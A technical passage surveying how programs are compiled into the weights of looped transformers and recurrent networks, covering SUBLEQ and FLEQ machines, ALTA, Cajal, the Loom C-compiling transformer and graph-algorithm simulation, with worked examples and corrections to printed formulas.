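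*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares the two kinds of loop by representing a computation as a graph in which each node is one operation. A model that writes tokens can compute one node per token, so its number of steps grows with the size of the graph. A looped transformer can compute all nodes at the same depth in one pass, so its number of passes grows with the length of the longest chain of dependencies.

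Looping takes fewer steps than writing one result per token only if some of the algorithm's operations can run at the same time. For example, computing the parity of 1,024 bits requires 1,023 XOR operations, so a model that writes one result per token needs 1,023 tokens. A looped model could combine the bits in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. The ALTA program shown above does the operations one after another, so it needs 1,023 passes.

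Xu and Sato's general proof allows a different looped network for each input length, and the number of weights grows with the size of the graph. The token-writing model only needs enough weights to compute a single node. ALTA's parity and addition programs avoid this growth because every position follows the same small set of rules.

A second difference is memory, because each generated token adds a place to store an intermediate result, while a looped transformer's sequence stays the same length. Xu and Sato (2025) therefore had to assume in *To CoT or To Loop?* that the intermediate results needed at any one time fit in memory proportional to the input's size. The SCAN program has the same problem, so it uses extra tokens to reserve the space in advance.

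Looping also takes more arithmetic per step. A token-writing model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it processes only the newest one. A looped transformer reprocesses the whole sequence on every pass. For 1,000 bits, the parity program with absolute positions makes 999 passes over 1,000 positions, or nearly a million updates, although each pass finishes only one position.

Xu and Sato argue that a pass over the whole sequence may still take about as long as generating one token, because fetching the stored keys and values for each token leaves much of the processor idle, while a full pass uses it more fully. Even if they are right, looping is faster only when it needs fewer steps than generating token by token.

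Token generation has an advantage over looping when randomness helps. By sampling tokens, a model can estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which an exact count would take too long. Xu and Sato prove, under standard complexity assumptions, that a deterministic looped model cannot produce some of these estimates.

A compiled model needs no training examples for either kind of loop. A trained model usually needs examples of the steps it writes as tokens, but a looped transformer can learn from inputs and answers alone, because its passes exchange vectors and gradients can flow from the final answer back through all of them. Inputs and answers don't specify what each pass should do, however, and *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) points out that a looped model's ability to execute programs doesn't determine what its loops do after training.

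### A compiler for recurrent networks

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of compilers and language models, describes compiling programs into network weights as still limited in program size and range of operations. In *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (2025), Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues add loops to these operations for recurrent networks, which update a state by applying the same weights at every step. Their language, Cajal, has no attention, and its loops repeat an operation a given number of times.

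The compiler represents the number of repetitions as a one-hot sequence $x$, in which $x_n = 1$ means "repeat $n$ times". If the matrix $A$ performs one iteration and the vector $b$ is the starting state, the loop becomes

$$g(x) = \sum_n x_n A^n b.$$

For example, let $b = (1, 0)$ stand for "true" and let $A$ swap the two entries, which is logical NOT. Applying $A$ three times gives $A^3 b = (0, 1)$, or "false". The loop therefore computes whether $n$, the number of repetitions, is even.

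The formula also works when $x$ is not one-hot. If a network assigns probability ½ to two repetitions and ½ to three, the output is (½, ½). A small change in these probabilities changes the output slightly, so gradients can pass through the loop to the network that assigns them. The sequence $x$ is infinite in principle, but an implementation has to cut it off at some maximum length.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that the compiled networks compute what the programs specify and that every program terminates. ALTA does not guarantee termination. A program's halting condition may never hold, and then only a limit on the number of layers stops the model.

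The compiler was tested on a task in which a network receives an image of a digit $n$ and has to blur it vertically $n$ times. The compiled program supplied the loop, while other networks had to learn to recognise the digit and apply the blur. This combination learned faster and from less data than a network without the compiled loop.

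## A looped transformer that executes instructions stored in its input

In the looped transformer of Giannou and colleagues, the program is part of the input, and each pass through the layers executes one instruction. Like a processor in each cycle, the layers must fetch an instruction and the numbers it refers to, compute a result, store it and determine which instruction comes next.

### The layout of the input

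The input is a matrix $X$ with $n$ columns, one for each position of the sequence. Each memory column holds one integer, and each instruction column holds one instruction. The remaining columns are working columns, which hold intermediate values.

Every memory and instruction column also contains its own address, which is the column's number in binary with −1 in place of 0. With 16 columns, for example, column 5 (0101) has the address $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$. An instruction refers to other columns through pointers, which are copies of their addresses. The first working column always contains the program counter, a pointer to the next instruction. A final row has a 1 in every working column and a 0 elsewhere, so that the feed-forward sub-layers can treat working columns differently from the others.

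An address takes $\log n$ dimensions (logarithms of $n$ are to base 2 here), so addressing 1,024 columns takes 10 dimensions, compared with 1,024 for a one-hot encoding.

Attention can still find a column by comparing addresses. In the dot product of two addresses, each bit on which they agree adds 1 and each bit on which they differ subtracts 1. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ differ in $k$ bits, then

$$p_i \cdot p_i = \log n, \qquad p_i \cdot p_j = \log n - 2k.$$

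With 16 columns, a match scores 4 and every other column scores at most 2.

### Reading and writing

Suppose the first working column contains a value $w$ and the pointer $p_i$, and the network has to replace $w$ with the value $v_i$ from column $i$. It does this mainly with one attention head, whose query and key matrices are identical and both add a column's pointer to its address. The sum is $p_i$ for the first working column, which has a pointer but no address, and also for column $i$, which has an address but no pointer. The first working column therefore scores $\log n$ with itself and with column $i$, and lower with all the others.

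After a sharp softmax, it gives half of its attention to each of the two. The head writes the average of their values into temporary rows:

$$t = \frac{w + v_i}{2}.$$

The feed-forward sub-layer then recovers $v_i$ by computing $2t - w$. If $w$ is 2 and $v_i$ is 7, the average $t$ is 4.5, and $2 \times 4.5 - 2 = 7$.

Only the working column should change, so the sub-layer uses the indicator row, $b$, and a large constant $C$:

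$$w \leftarrow w + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(t-w) - C(1-b)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-2(t-w) - C(1-b)\big)$$

In a working column, $b$ is 1 and the terms with $C$ vanish. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, the update adds $2(t-w)$ to $w$, which gives $2t - w$. In every other column, $b$ is 0 and $-C$ makes both ReLU inputs negative, so nothing changes. The same sub-layer resets the temporary rows to 0, as ALTA's clearing rules do for its attention heads.

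Writing uses the same attention step. Column $i$ also divides its attention between itself and the working column, so its temporary rows contain the same average $t$. To write, the feed-forward sub-layer updates the columns where $b$ is 0:

$$v \leftarrow v + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2(t-v) - Cb\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-2(t-v) - Cb\big)$$

Column $i$ receives $2t - v_i = w$. Each of the other memory columns attends only to itself, so its average equals its own value and it stays the same. Giannou and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign before the last term, but the two terms would then give an absolute value, and writing could never change a stored bit from 1 to −1.

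### How sharp the attention must be

Even with a large multiplier $\lambda$, softmax leaves a little attention on the wrong columns. Giannou and colleagues add up the resulting errors over a matrix with $d$ rows and $n$ columns whose entries are no larger than $G$. They find that the total error is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\lambda > \ln\frac{G\,d\,n^3}{\varepsilon}.$$

This gives a multiplier of about 28 for 105 rows, 1,024 columns, entries of size 1 and an error of 0.1. Doubling the number of columns raises it by only about 2. Half the multiplier would give the same guarantee, because a single differing bit lowers the score by 2.

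Even small errors could build up over thousands of passes. In the machine described below, however, every entry of $X$ should be −1, 0 or 1, so a feed-forward sub-layer can round it at the end of each pass:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1-\varepsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+\varepsilon) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\varepsilon)}{1-2\varepsilon} - 1$$

This function is flat around −1, 0 and 1 and steep in between. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it maps 0.93 to exactly 1. It works for any error bound below ½, and no error carries over to the next pass.

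### Adding and branching

To move to the next instruction, the network adds 1 to the program counter, which is a binary number. Adding by hand means working from right to left and passing on a carry. A single feed-forward sub-layer can compute all the bits at once by treating parts of the numbers as ordinary integers. To find bit $i$ of a sum, counted from the right, it takes the lowest $i$ bits of both numbers and adds their values to get $s$. Bit $i$ is 1 exactly when

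$$2^{i-1} \le s < 2^i \quad\text{or}\quad 3 \cdot 2^{i-1} \le s < 2^{i+1}.$$

Take 5 + 1, or 101 + 001 in binary:

- For bit 1, $s = 1 + 1 = 2$. The condition holds only for 1 and 3, so the bit is 0.
- For bit 2, $s = 1 + 1 = 2$. The condition holds for 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the bit is 1.
- For bit 3, $s = 5 + 1 = 6$. The condition holds from 4 to 7, so the bit is 1.

The result is 110, which is 6 in decimal. To test whether $s$ is at least a threshold $k$, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-k+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-k)$, which is 1 if so and 0 otherwise. Each bit needs six hidden units to test three thresholds and two more to remove the old value from the residual stream, so adding two $N$-bit numbers takes $8N$ hidden units.

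The small circuit has to compute with large numbers. With 32-bit integers, $s$ can exceed eight billion, and the hidden units must distinguish sums that differ by 1. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers aren't precise enough for this, because they represent every integer exactly only up to about 16.8 million.

For a conditional jump, the network needs a flag $f$ that is 1 if a number is zero or negative. Integers are in two's complement, the usual binary format for signed numbers, in which the top bit $b_N$ of an $N$-bit integer is worth $-2^{N-1}$. A number is negative if its top bit is set, and zero if no bit is set. With bits written as ±1, the flag is

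$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_N) + \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\Big).$$

The second term is 1 only if all the bits are −1, since the sum is then $-N$. (The paper prints $1 + N$, which doesn't give this result.) The flag then chooses between the next address in order, $p_{\text{next}}$, and the jump target, $p_c$:

$$p_{\text{PC}} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_{\text{next}} - f) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p_c - (1-f)\big) - 1$$

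If $f$ is 0, the term with $p_c$ is zero, because none of its entries exceeds 1. The other term turns 1 into 2 and −1 into 0, and subtracting 1 restores the address. If $f$ is 1, the same happens with the two addresses swapped.

### One SUBLEQ instruction in nine layers

SUBLEQ stands for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". The instruction SUBLEQ(a, b, c) does the following:

```
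mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
if mem[b] <= 0: go to instruction c
otherwise: go to the next instruction
```

Other operations are short sequences of SUBLEQ instructions. To add x to y, a program subtracts x from a cell z that contains 0, which leaves −x there, and then subtracts z from y. SUBLEQ(z, z, c) sets z to 0 and always jumps to c.

An instruction consists of three pointers, so it takes up $3\log n$ rows, and an $N$-bit integer in memory takes up $N$ rows. The working column needs $2N$ rows for two integers, $3\log n$ for the current instruction and $\log n$ for the program counter. The addresses and the indicator take up the rest, which makes

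$$8\log n + 3N + 1$$

rows in total. With 1,024 columns and 8-bit integers, the width is 105. The count omits the temporary rows, but they don't change the order of growth, $O(\log n + N)$.

A small example has 16 columns and 4-bit integers. Column 0 is the working column, columns 1 to 7 are memory and columns 8 to 15 contain instructions. The program counter is 8, column 8 contains SUBLEQ(3, 4, 12), column 3 contains 5 and column 4 contains 3. The network subtracts a number by adding its negative, which it computes in two's complement by flipping all the bits and adding 1. The table shows ordinary binary digits in place of ±1.

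| Layer | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the instruction in column 8 | Pointers to 3, 4 and 12 |
| 2 | Read columns 3 and 4, and flip the bits of the first value | 1010 and 0011 |
| 3 | Add 1 to the flipped value | 1011, or −5 |
| 4 | Add the two values | 1110, or −2 |
| 5 | Write the result to column 4 | mem[4] = −2 |
| 6 | Compute the flag | 1, because −2 ≤ 0 |
| 7–8 | Compute the next address in order, 9, and choose between it and 12 | Program counter = 12 |
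| 9 | Round every entry | Errors removed |

Layer 2 needs two heads because it reads two columns at once. Layers 1 and 5 need one head each, and the attention sub-layers in the other layers do nothing. Giannou and colleagues list steps that add up to ten layers, but they note that the previous step's feed-forward sub-layer can do part of the subtraction. Flipping the bits in layer 2 gives their total of nine. Turkcan's Loom later shortened this pipeline.

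The model has no halting test like ALTA's. Instead, every program ends with an instruction that subtracts 0 from a cell containing −1 and has itself as the jump target. The result is always −1, so the program counter stays where it is. The user has to choose the number of passes, but extra passes don't change the program's result.

A run of 1,000 instructions passes through 9,000 layers. If every column attends to every other, the computation in each layer grows with $n^2$. Giannou and colleagues point out that only the working columns need to attend to the whole sequence, so the computation could grow in proportion to $n$ instead.

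### Replacing subtraction with a choice of functions

Multiplying two numbers in SUBLEQ takes a loop of subtractions, and inverting a matrix would take a very long program. Giannou and colleagues therefore designed a second machine, FLEQ, whose instruction can apply any function from a fixed list:

```
mem[c] = f_m(mem[a], mem[b])
if mem[flag] <= 0: go to instruction p
```

Besides the addresses, the instruction contains the function's number $m$ and the size of the operands. Memory now stores real numbers, vectors and matrices of up to $d \times d$ entries. A matrix takes up $d$ consecutive columns, and its pointer gives the address of the first. Each working column adds its own offset to the pointer, so $d$ working columns can read the whole matrix in one step.

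Each function is a small transformer with its own rows in the working columns. The network compares $m$ with each function's number, the same way it compares addresses, and copies the operands only into the rows of the matching function. All the functions run on every pass, but only the matching one has operands to work on. The depth is therefore 9 plus the number of layers in the deepest function. Each additional function adds heads and rows.

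Matrix multiplication takes two layers. An attention head's scores are dot products, so they already contain the entries of a matrix product, but the softmax exponentiates them and divides by the sum of the exponentials. To recover the entries, the construction multiplies the scores by a small constant $c$, because $e^{cx}$ is close to $1 + cx$ when $cx$ is small. It also adds some very large scores, which dominate the sum and make it nearly constant. The value matrix cancels that constant, and the feed-forward sub-layer subtracts 1 and divides by $c$. For $x = 3$ and $c = 0.001$, the exponential is 1.0030045 and the result is 3.0045. A smaller $c$ reduces the error but requires enough precision to represent smaller differences from 1.

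Reciprocals and square roots take three layers. A softmax between one varying score and fixed alternatives is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The construction approximates each function over a limited range with a weighted sum of $m$ sigmoids, using one head for each sigmoid. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ for reciprocals and $1/m$ for square roots. With addition and subtraction, which also take three layers, these functions make a 12-layer calculator. Transposing a matrix takes four layers, which brings the total to 13.

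### Matrix inversion, power iteration and gradient descent

To invert a matrix $A$, Giannou and colleagues use Newton's method, which improves an estimate $X$ of the inverse by replacing it with $X(2I - AX)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With ordinary numbers, the reciprocal of 4 is a simple example. Starting from 0.1, the estimates are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499, and they approach 0.25. The FLEQ program is short:

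```
1  x = mul(x, a)        # first estimate: a small multiple of A
2  a = transpose(a)
3  y = mul(a, x)        # AX
4  y = sub(2I, y)       # 2I - AX
5  y = transpose(y)
6  x = mul(x, y)        # new estimate
7  t = sub(t, -1)       # count the iteration
8  if t <= 0 go to 3
```

The extra transposes are there because `mul` transposes its first argument before multiplying. A hand trace shows that line 6 gives the intended product if $A$ is symmetric, but not in general. If `t` starts at −9, the program does ten iterations in 62 passes, or 806 layers of computation.

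Power iteration finds the eigenvector that belongs to a matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute terms, which is the direction that the matrix stretches most. The program multiplies a vector by the matrix again and again, then divides the vector by its length. For the division, it computes $1/\sqrt{S}$ from the squared length $S$ with another Newton iteration,

$$x \leftarrow x\left(\tfrac{3}{2} - \tfrac{S}{2}x^2\right),$$

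which avoids the approximation errors of the reciprocal and square-root functions. The program starts at $x = 1$, where the iteration converges if $S$ is below 3 and diverges if $S$ is above 5, so the matrix needs suitable scaling beforehand.

The gradient descent program trains a linear model whose weights are in the memory columns, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. For a data point with input $x$ and label $y$, it replaces the weight $w$ with $w - \eta(wx - y)x$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $w = 2$, $x = 3$, $y = 12$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the prediction is 6, the error is −6 and the new weight is 2.9. The update takes five instructions, and moving to the next data point takes five more. At one instruction per pass, going through 100 data points ten times takes about 10,000 passes. A longer program trains a network with one hidden layer, using backpropagation to compute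 the gradients.

All of these programs run on 13 layers, but for activation functions other than the sigmoid, the number of heads may have to grow polynomially with the number of training steps and data points. The paper's summary lists a single head for the three programs, although the detailed construction uses three heads to read from memory.

Errors are harder to control than with SUBLEQ, because the network can't round real numbers back to known values. Giannou and colleagues keep the total error of $T$ steps below $\varepsilon$ by limiting the error of each step to $\varepsilon/T$. The weights depend on this limit through the softmax multiplier and the constant $c$, so a network compiled for 100 steps may not be accurate enough for 10,000. The first version of the paper left measuring these errors to future work.

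### In what sense the machine is universal

Giannou and colleagues call their network a universal computer. A computer is Turing complete if it can run every program that a Turing machine can, and they note that a SUBLEQ computer is Turing complete only with infinite memory. A looped transformer with a fixed width, precision and input length has a finite number of states. With 100 memory cells of 8 bits and 100 instructions, there are $2^{800} \times 100$ combinations of memory contents and program counter. Each state determines the next, so the machine must eventually either reach its end instruction or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. In principle, running it long enough would show which, whereas no general method can determine whether a Turing machine halts. Physical computers are finite in the same way. For a fixed network, "universal" can therefore only mean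 that the same weights run any program that fits in the input along with its data.

Turing completeness is a property of the whole family of networks, one for each size. Doubling the number of columns adds a bit to every address and pointer, which adds eight rows to the matrix. The weight matrices and the softmax multiplier must also grow, but the depth stays at nine layers. ALTA's parity program with relative positions, by contrast, uses the same weights for inputs of any length.

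Giannou and colleagues' proof translates the programs of a Minsky machine into SUBLEQ. A Minsky machine has a fixed set of counters, so its memory can grow only through the numbers they hold. It has two instructions. One adds 1 to a counter, and the other jumps if a counter is 0 and otherwise subtracts 1. A SUBLEQ program adds 1 by subtracting −1. For the conditional jump, it can subtract 0 and jump if the result is at most zero, then subtract 1 if it hasn't jumped. The paper's translation takes five instructions because it also covers negative values.

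A Minsky machine needs only a few counters, but their values have no upper limit, so the network's integers need more bits as the counters grow. Adding memory columns doesn't help, because SUBLEQ programs on this machine can't change their own instructions and each instruction refers to at most two memory cells. A program with 50 instructions can therefore never use more than 100 cells.

Higher precision also provides more memory, because a single number with unlimited digits can store any amount of data. Giannou and colleagues note that earlier proofs of transformers' Turing completeness typically relied on very high or infinite precision.

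A looped network can run SUBLEQ without attention. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) uses a 23-layer feed-forward network that processes one bit per loop and passes on a carry, so an instruction on $d$-bit numbers takes $d$ loops. The paper concludes that the network can run any program with enough iterations. But a network of fixed size has a fixed amount of memory, however many times it loops. Giannou and colleagues argue that attention reduces the depth needed, because a ReLU network that approximates $x^2$ needs more layers as the permitted error shrinks, while their attention-based multiplication always takes two layers.

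### ALTA's SUBLEQ interpreter

Shaw and colleagues wrote a SUBLEQ interpreter in ALTA that keeps the program and the data in the same memory. Every position holds one integer, and three consecutive integers form an instruction. Execution starts at position 0 and stops when the program jumps to a negative address.

Because instructions are ordinary memory, a program can change them. For example, it can add up a list by increasing the address in its subtraction instruction by 1 each time round a loop, so the same few instructions handle a list of any length that fits in memory. Giannou and colleagues' SUBLEQ machine needs a separate instruction for each element of the list, but FLEQ does not. The gradient descent program changes the pointers in three of its instructions to move to the next data point.

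For each instruction, ALTA's interpreter needs three passes through its single layer. These passes check the instruction's addresses, subtract and store the result, and select the next instruction. The layer has five heads, three to fetch the parts of the instruction and two to fetch the values it refers to.

The shorter cycle requires a much wider feed-forward sub-layer, because ALTA has to list the possible subtractions case by case. For 8-bit integers, the sub-layer needs on the order of $256^3$ hidden units, or nearly 17 million. The range of values also limits memory size, because an instruction has to store each address in a single position. Shaw and colleagues checked the compiled interpreter on simple SUBLEQ programs.

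## Adding instructions and a C compiler without adding layers

On the machines of Giannou and colleagues, adding operations requires either longer programs, as with SUBLEQ, or a larger network, as with FLEQ. In April 2026, Turkcan released Loom, a looped transformer with 22 instructions. Each instruction takes one pass through Loom's eight layers, and a compiler translates programs written in a subset of C into these instructions.

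### Instructions and layout

By default, Loom has 1,024 columns: 32 working columns, 64 memory columns that each hold an 8-bit integer, and 928 instruction columns. As in Giannou and colleagues' machine, bits are −1 or 1 and an instruction consists of three addresses, a, b and c. Programs never need a working column as an operand, so Loom can use values of a from 0 to 20 as codes for 21 new instructions. If a is 32 or more, the instruction is a SUBLEQ.

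Turkcan describes a test for SUBLEQ that reads only one bit of the operand `a`, the bit with value 32. That bit is 0 for addresses 64 to 95, the upper half of the default memory, so a complete test must also read higher bits. Turkcan's project page does mention several bits.

As an illustration, the C loop on the left, which adds up the numbers from n down to 1, could become the four instructions on the right:

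```
while (n != 0) {        96   JZ   n, 100
    s = s + n;          97   ADD  s, n
    n = n - 1;          98   DEC  n
}                       99   JMP  96
```

JZ jumps to instruction 100 if n is 0. With n = 3, the loop takes 13 passes, four for each round and one for the last test. A HALT instruction sets the program counter to 0, the signal for whoever runs the model to stop.

### The eight layers

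| Layer | Attention heads | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fetch the instruction at the program counter |
| 2 | 3 | Read the values at a, b and c, and prepare two operands |
| 3 | 2 | Follow a pointer or search memory, then round the operands |
| 4 | 0 | Subtract one operand from the other |
| 5 | 2 | Write the result to memory |
| 6 | 0 | Compute the branch flag and the next address in order |
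| 7 | 0 | Choose between that address and the jump target |
| 8 | 0 | Round the memory and the program counter |

The heads find columns by comparing addresses, as before. With Loom's multiplier of 10, an address that differs in one bit receives about two billionths ($e^{-20}$) as much attention as a match.

In layer 1, column 0 divides its attention equally between itself and the instruction it needs. Column 0 contains no instruction, so the attention head outputs the needed instruction's bits at half their size. The feed-forward sub-layer then restores each bit to 1 or −1 based on its sign.

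Layer 2 identifies the instruction code with units that work like ALTA's rules. Each unit compares all ten bits of *a* with the bits of one code and has a bias of −9.5. Its input, including the bias, is 0.5 if every bit matches and −1.5 if one differs, so only the units for the current instruction are active.

### One subtraction for every instruction

All instructions share the same layers for arithmetic. Layer 2 prepares two operands whose difference is the result, and layer 4 subtracts them. In the table, [x] stands for the value at address x.

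| Instruction | First operand | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| SUBLEQ | [b] | [a] |
| SUB | [b] | [c] |
| ADD | [b] | −[c] |
| INC, DEC (add or subtract 1) | [b] | −1 or 1 |
| MOV (copy) | [c] | 0 |
| AND, OR, XOR | bitwise result | 0 |
| SHL, SHR (shift left or right) | shifted [b] | 0 |
| CMOV (copy if [b] is negative) | [c] or [b] | 0 |
| SWAP | [c] | 0 |
| LOAD (read through a pointer) | value the pointer leads to | 0 |
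| FIND (search memory) | index of the match | 0 |
| STORE (write through a pointer) | [b] | 0 |
| MULACC (one multiplication step) | [b] shifted left | −[c] or 0 |
| JMP, JZ, JNZ, CMP, HALT | [b] | 0 |

For most instructions, the subtraction only passes a finished value through. For AND, for example, layer 2 starts with [b] and clears each bit that is 1 in [b] and 0 in [c], before anything reaches layer 4. The jump instructions write [b] back unchanged, and layer 6 decides whether to jump. SWAP uses the second head in layer 5 to write the old [b] to address c at the same time.

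Adding instructions to Loom therefore mainly requires more width. In layer 2, INC needs one hidden unit, ADD needs 32 and MULACC needs 40. The instructions use about 340 of the layer's 640 hidden units, while the subtraction needs only 80.

This works only if layer 2 can prepare suitable operands in one step. Loom has no such step for a complete multiplication, so MULACC performs one round of the binary method. It shifts [b] one place left and adds [c] if the bit that drops out is 1. With 4-bit numbers, multiplying 3 by 2 changes 0011 to 0110, 1100, 1010 and finally 0110, which is 6. For signed 8-bit numbers, the compiler's `mul` function produces 22 instructions and takes 24 passes.

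### Subtracting with six units per bit

Loom subtracts in one layer instead of Giannou and colleagues' three.

Let $P$ be the value of the bit to compute: 1, 2, 4 and so on. Bits above this position have no influence on it, so the network takes only this bit and the lower ones from both numbers, reads them as ordinary non-negative integers and subtracts. The difference $D$ lies between $-(2P-1)$ and $2P-1$. The result bit is 1 exactly when

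$$-P \le D \le -1 \quad\text{or}\quad P \le D \le 2P-1.$$

If $D$ is negative, the subtraction borrows $2P$ from the higher bits. Adding $2P$ moves the first range to $P \le D + 2P \le 2P-1$, where the bit worth $P$ is 1.

Loom tests thresholds with pairs of ReLUs, as Giannou and colleagues do in their addition. Three pairs, each giving 1 or 0, test whether $D \ge -P$, whether $D \le -1$ and whether $D \ge P$:

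$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(D+P+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(D+P)\\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-D) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-D-1)\\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(D-P+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(D-P)\\ r &= 2(u_1+u_2+u_3) - 3 \end{aligned}$$

Two of the tests succeed when the bit should be 1, which gives $r = 1$. Otherwise only one succeeds, which gives $r = -1$. For 3 − 5, or 0011 − 0101, the four bits are:

| $P$ | Lower bits of 3 | Lower bits of 5 | $D$ | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | $r$ | Bit |
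|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

From the highest bit to the lowest, the result is 1110, which is −2 in two's complement.

This is close to Giannou and colleagues' addition method, which tests a sum against $P$, $2P$ and $3P$. Loom shifts the thresholds instead of replacing a number by its negative, which would shift the sum by $2P$. Turkcan proved that the method works for any number of bits and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs.

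### Rounding before errors spread

The subtraction is exact only if its inputs are exact. To compute the top bit of an 8-bit result, it multiplies the top bit of each number by 64. If one of these bits is 0.99 instead of 1, $D$ can be −0.64 where it should be 0. The pair for $D \le -1$ then gives 0.64, so the result is 0.28 instead of −1.

Layer 3 therefore rounds both operands before the subtraction. Any value within 0.1 of 1 or −1 becomes exactly 1 or −1, through the kind of step function that Giannou and colleagues apply at the end of each pass. Turkcan found this extra rounding necessary because the three heads in layer 2 cause larger errors than the reads for SUBLEQ alone.

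Layer 8 rounds again, but only the memory and the program counter, which have to last until the next pass. It skips rows that contain legitimate zeros, such as the one that marks the working columns. Rounding can't repair an error that is too large, because a bit that has changed from 1 to −1 looks like any other valid bit.

### Pointers and the Sudoku solver

C programs often write to an array element whose index they have just computed. Without a special instruction for this, Loom's compiler would have to generate a branch for every possible index. For the 81 cells of a Sudoku grid, a single write would take about 400 instructions.

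With STORE, it takes four. STORE reads a pointer in layer 2 and writes the corresponding address over b in the working column. Layer 5 needs no changes because it always writes to the address in that position.

The complete Sudoku solver went from 1,085 instructions to 284. It now fits in a version of Loom with 512 columns and a width of 146; it previously needed 2,048 columns and a width of 164. The model file shrank from 29 MB to 7.4 MB.

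### Size, speed and tests

The default model has a width of $9\log n + 8N + 1 = 155$ for $n = 1{,}024$ columns and $N = 8$ bits. Of its about 4.7 million parameters, 99.9% are zero, and the rest take only 27 different values. Its biases are matrices with a separate value for each column, whereas a standard transformer uses the same biases at every position.

One pass takes about 10 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4080 graphics card, so Loom executes about 100 instructions per second. A step of the game Snake needs about 84 instructions, or nearly a second, and a step of a simple 3D shooter needs about 500, or five seconds. Turkcan also provides an ordinary interpreter that executes the same instructions without the transformer. Some demonstrations on the project page use it, for example to run the enemies in a version of Doom.

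On a programmable chip, a pass took about 0.3 seconds. The chip version replaces softmax with a simpler rule that keeps the two best-scoring columns for each column. If their scores are nearly equal, each gets half the attention. Otherwise, the better one gets all of it. With this rule, the chip doesn't need to store a table of 1,024 × 1,024 attention values. The only result Turkcan reports from the chip itself is one instruction that changed a 5 to a 6.

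Loom passed all 111 tests in software. Of these, 42 checked individual instructions, 19 checked SWAP and other combinations of writes, and 50 ran compiled C programs for up to 1,000 passes. The transformer and the interpreter agreed on every program tested. Unlike the proof for subtraction, these tests don't cover every possible input or program.

### What the compiler cannot translate

The compiler handles integer variables, comparisons, `if`, `while`, `for` and arrays of constant size. It replaces each function call with a copy of the function's code, but only one level deep, so it doesn't support recursion.

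In all three published versions, integers have 8 bits and range from −128 to 127. The smallest version holds 160 integers and 320 instructions, the default holds 64 and 928, and the largest holds 224 and 1,792. A program has to be recompiled for each version because its addresses change.

Invalid pointers produce undefined results. Attention always selects something, so LOAD may read the wrong column and STORE may overwrite the wrong one. FIND requires the value to occur exactly once in memory. If it occurs at indices 3 and 5, the head averages the two indices bit by bit, and the bits that differ become 0, which is not a valid bit value. The compiler does not check for duplicates.

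### Ten layers or nine

Turkcan compares Loom with a ten-layer SUBLEQ machine and attributes that machine to Giannou and colleagues. It uses one layer to fetch the instruction, two to read its operands, three to subtract, one to write and three to branch. The lemma in Giannou and colleagues' paper gives nine layers. According to Loom's project page, their paper describes 13 layers and their released code uses ten, but in the paper 13 is the depth of the larger FLEQ machine.

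Starting from ten layers, Loom saves two on subtraction, one by computing the branch flag and the next address together, and one by rounding the operands in an existing layer. Following pointers and the final rounding add two layers, for a total of eight. This is only one layer fewer than in the lemma, and Loom's main improvement is that it supports more instructions.

### The cost of removing attention

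The 23-layer feed-forward network in *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* stores the memory, the program and the registers in a single vector instead of in columns. It uses two layers for each read, two to write, seven to subtract, six to add and four to branch. The instruction and its data need separate reads, so the total is 23 layers.

Each layer is as wide as the whole state, so every additional bit of memory widens all 23 layers. A vector of 1,024 numbers has room for 20 instructions and 382 bits of memory. In a looped transformer, additional memory adds columns, and the width grows only with the length of an address.

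The paper nevertheless claims a speed advantage. Its weight matrices differ from the identity matrix only by a product of two narrow matrices, so a pass over a state of size $n$ takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, compared with $n^2$ for a looped transformer. That advantage disappears if only the working columns attend to the whole sequence, as Giannou and colleagues suggested. The feed-forward network also needs several passes for each instruction.

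### Graph algorithms with the graph outside the input

*Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) puts individual algorithms into the weights instead of a general instruction set. A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, like towns connected by roads. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each node, and each entry gives the length of the edge between two nodes, or 0 if there is none.

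Adding this matrix to the input would make the network wider for larger graphs. Listing the edges instead would require a position for every edge. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore keep the matrix separate and add attention heads whose output it multiplies. In effect, such a head marks one node, and the matrix then gives every other node the length of its edge to the marked one. In this example, node 2 has edges of length 4 and 1 to nodes 1 and 3:

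$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&4&0\\ 4&0&1\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0\\1\\0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4\\0\\1 \end{pmatrix}$$

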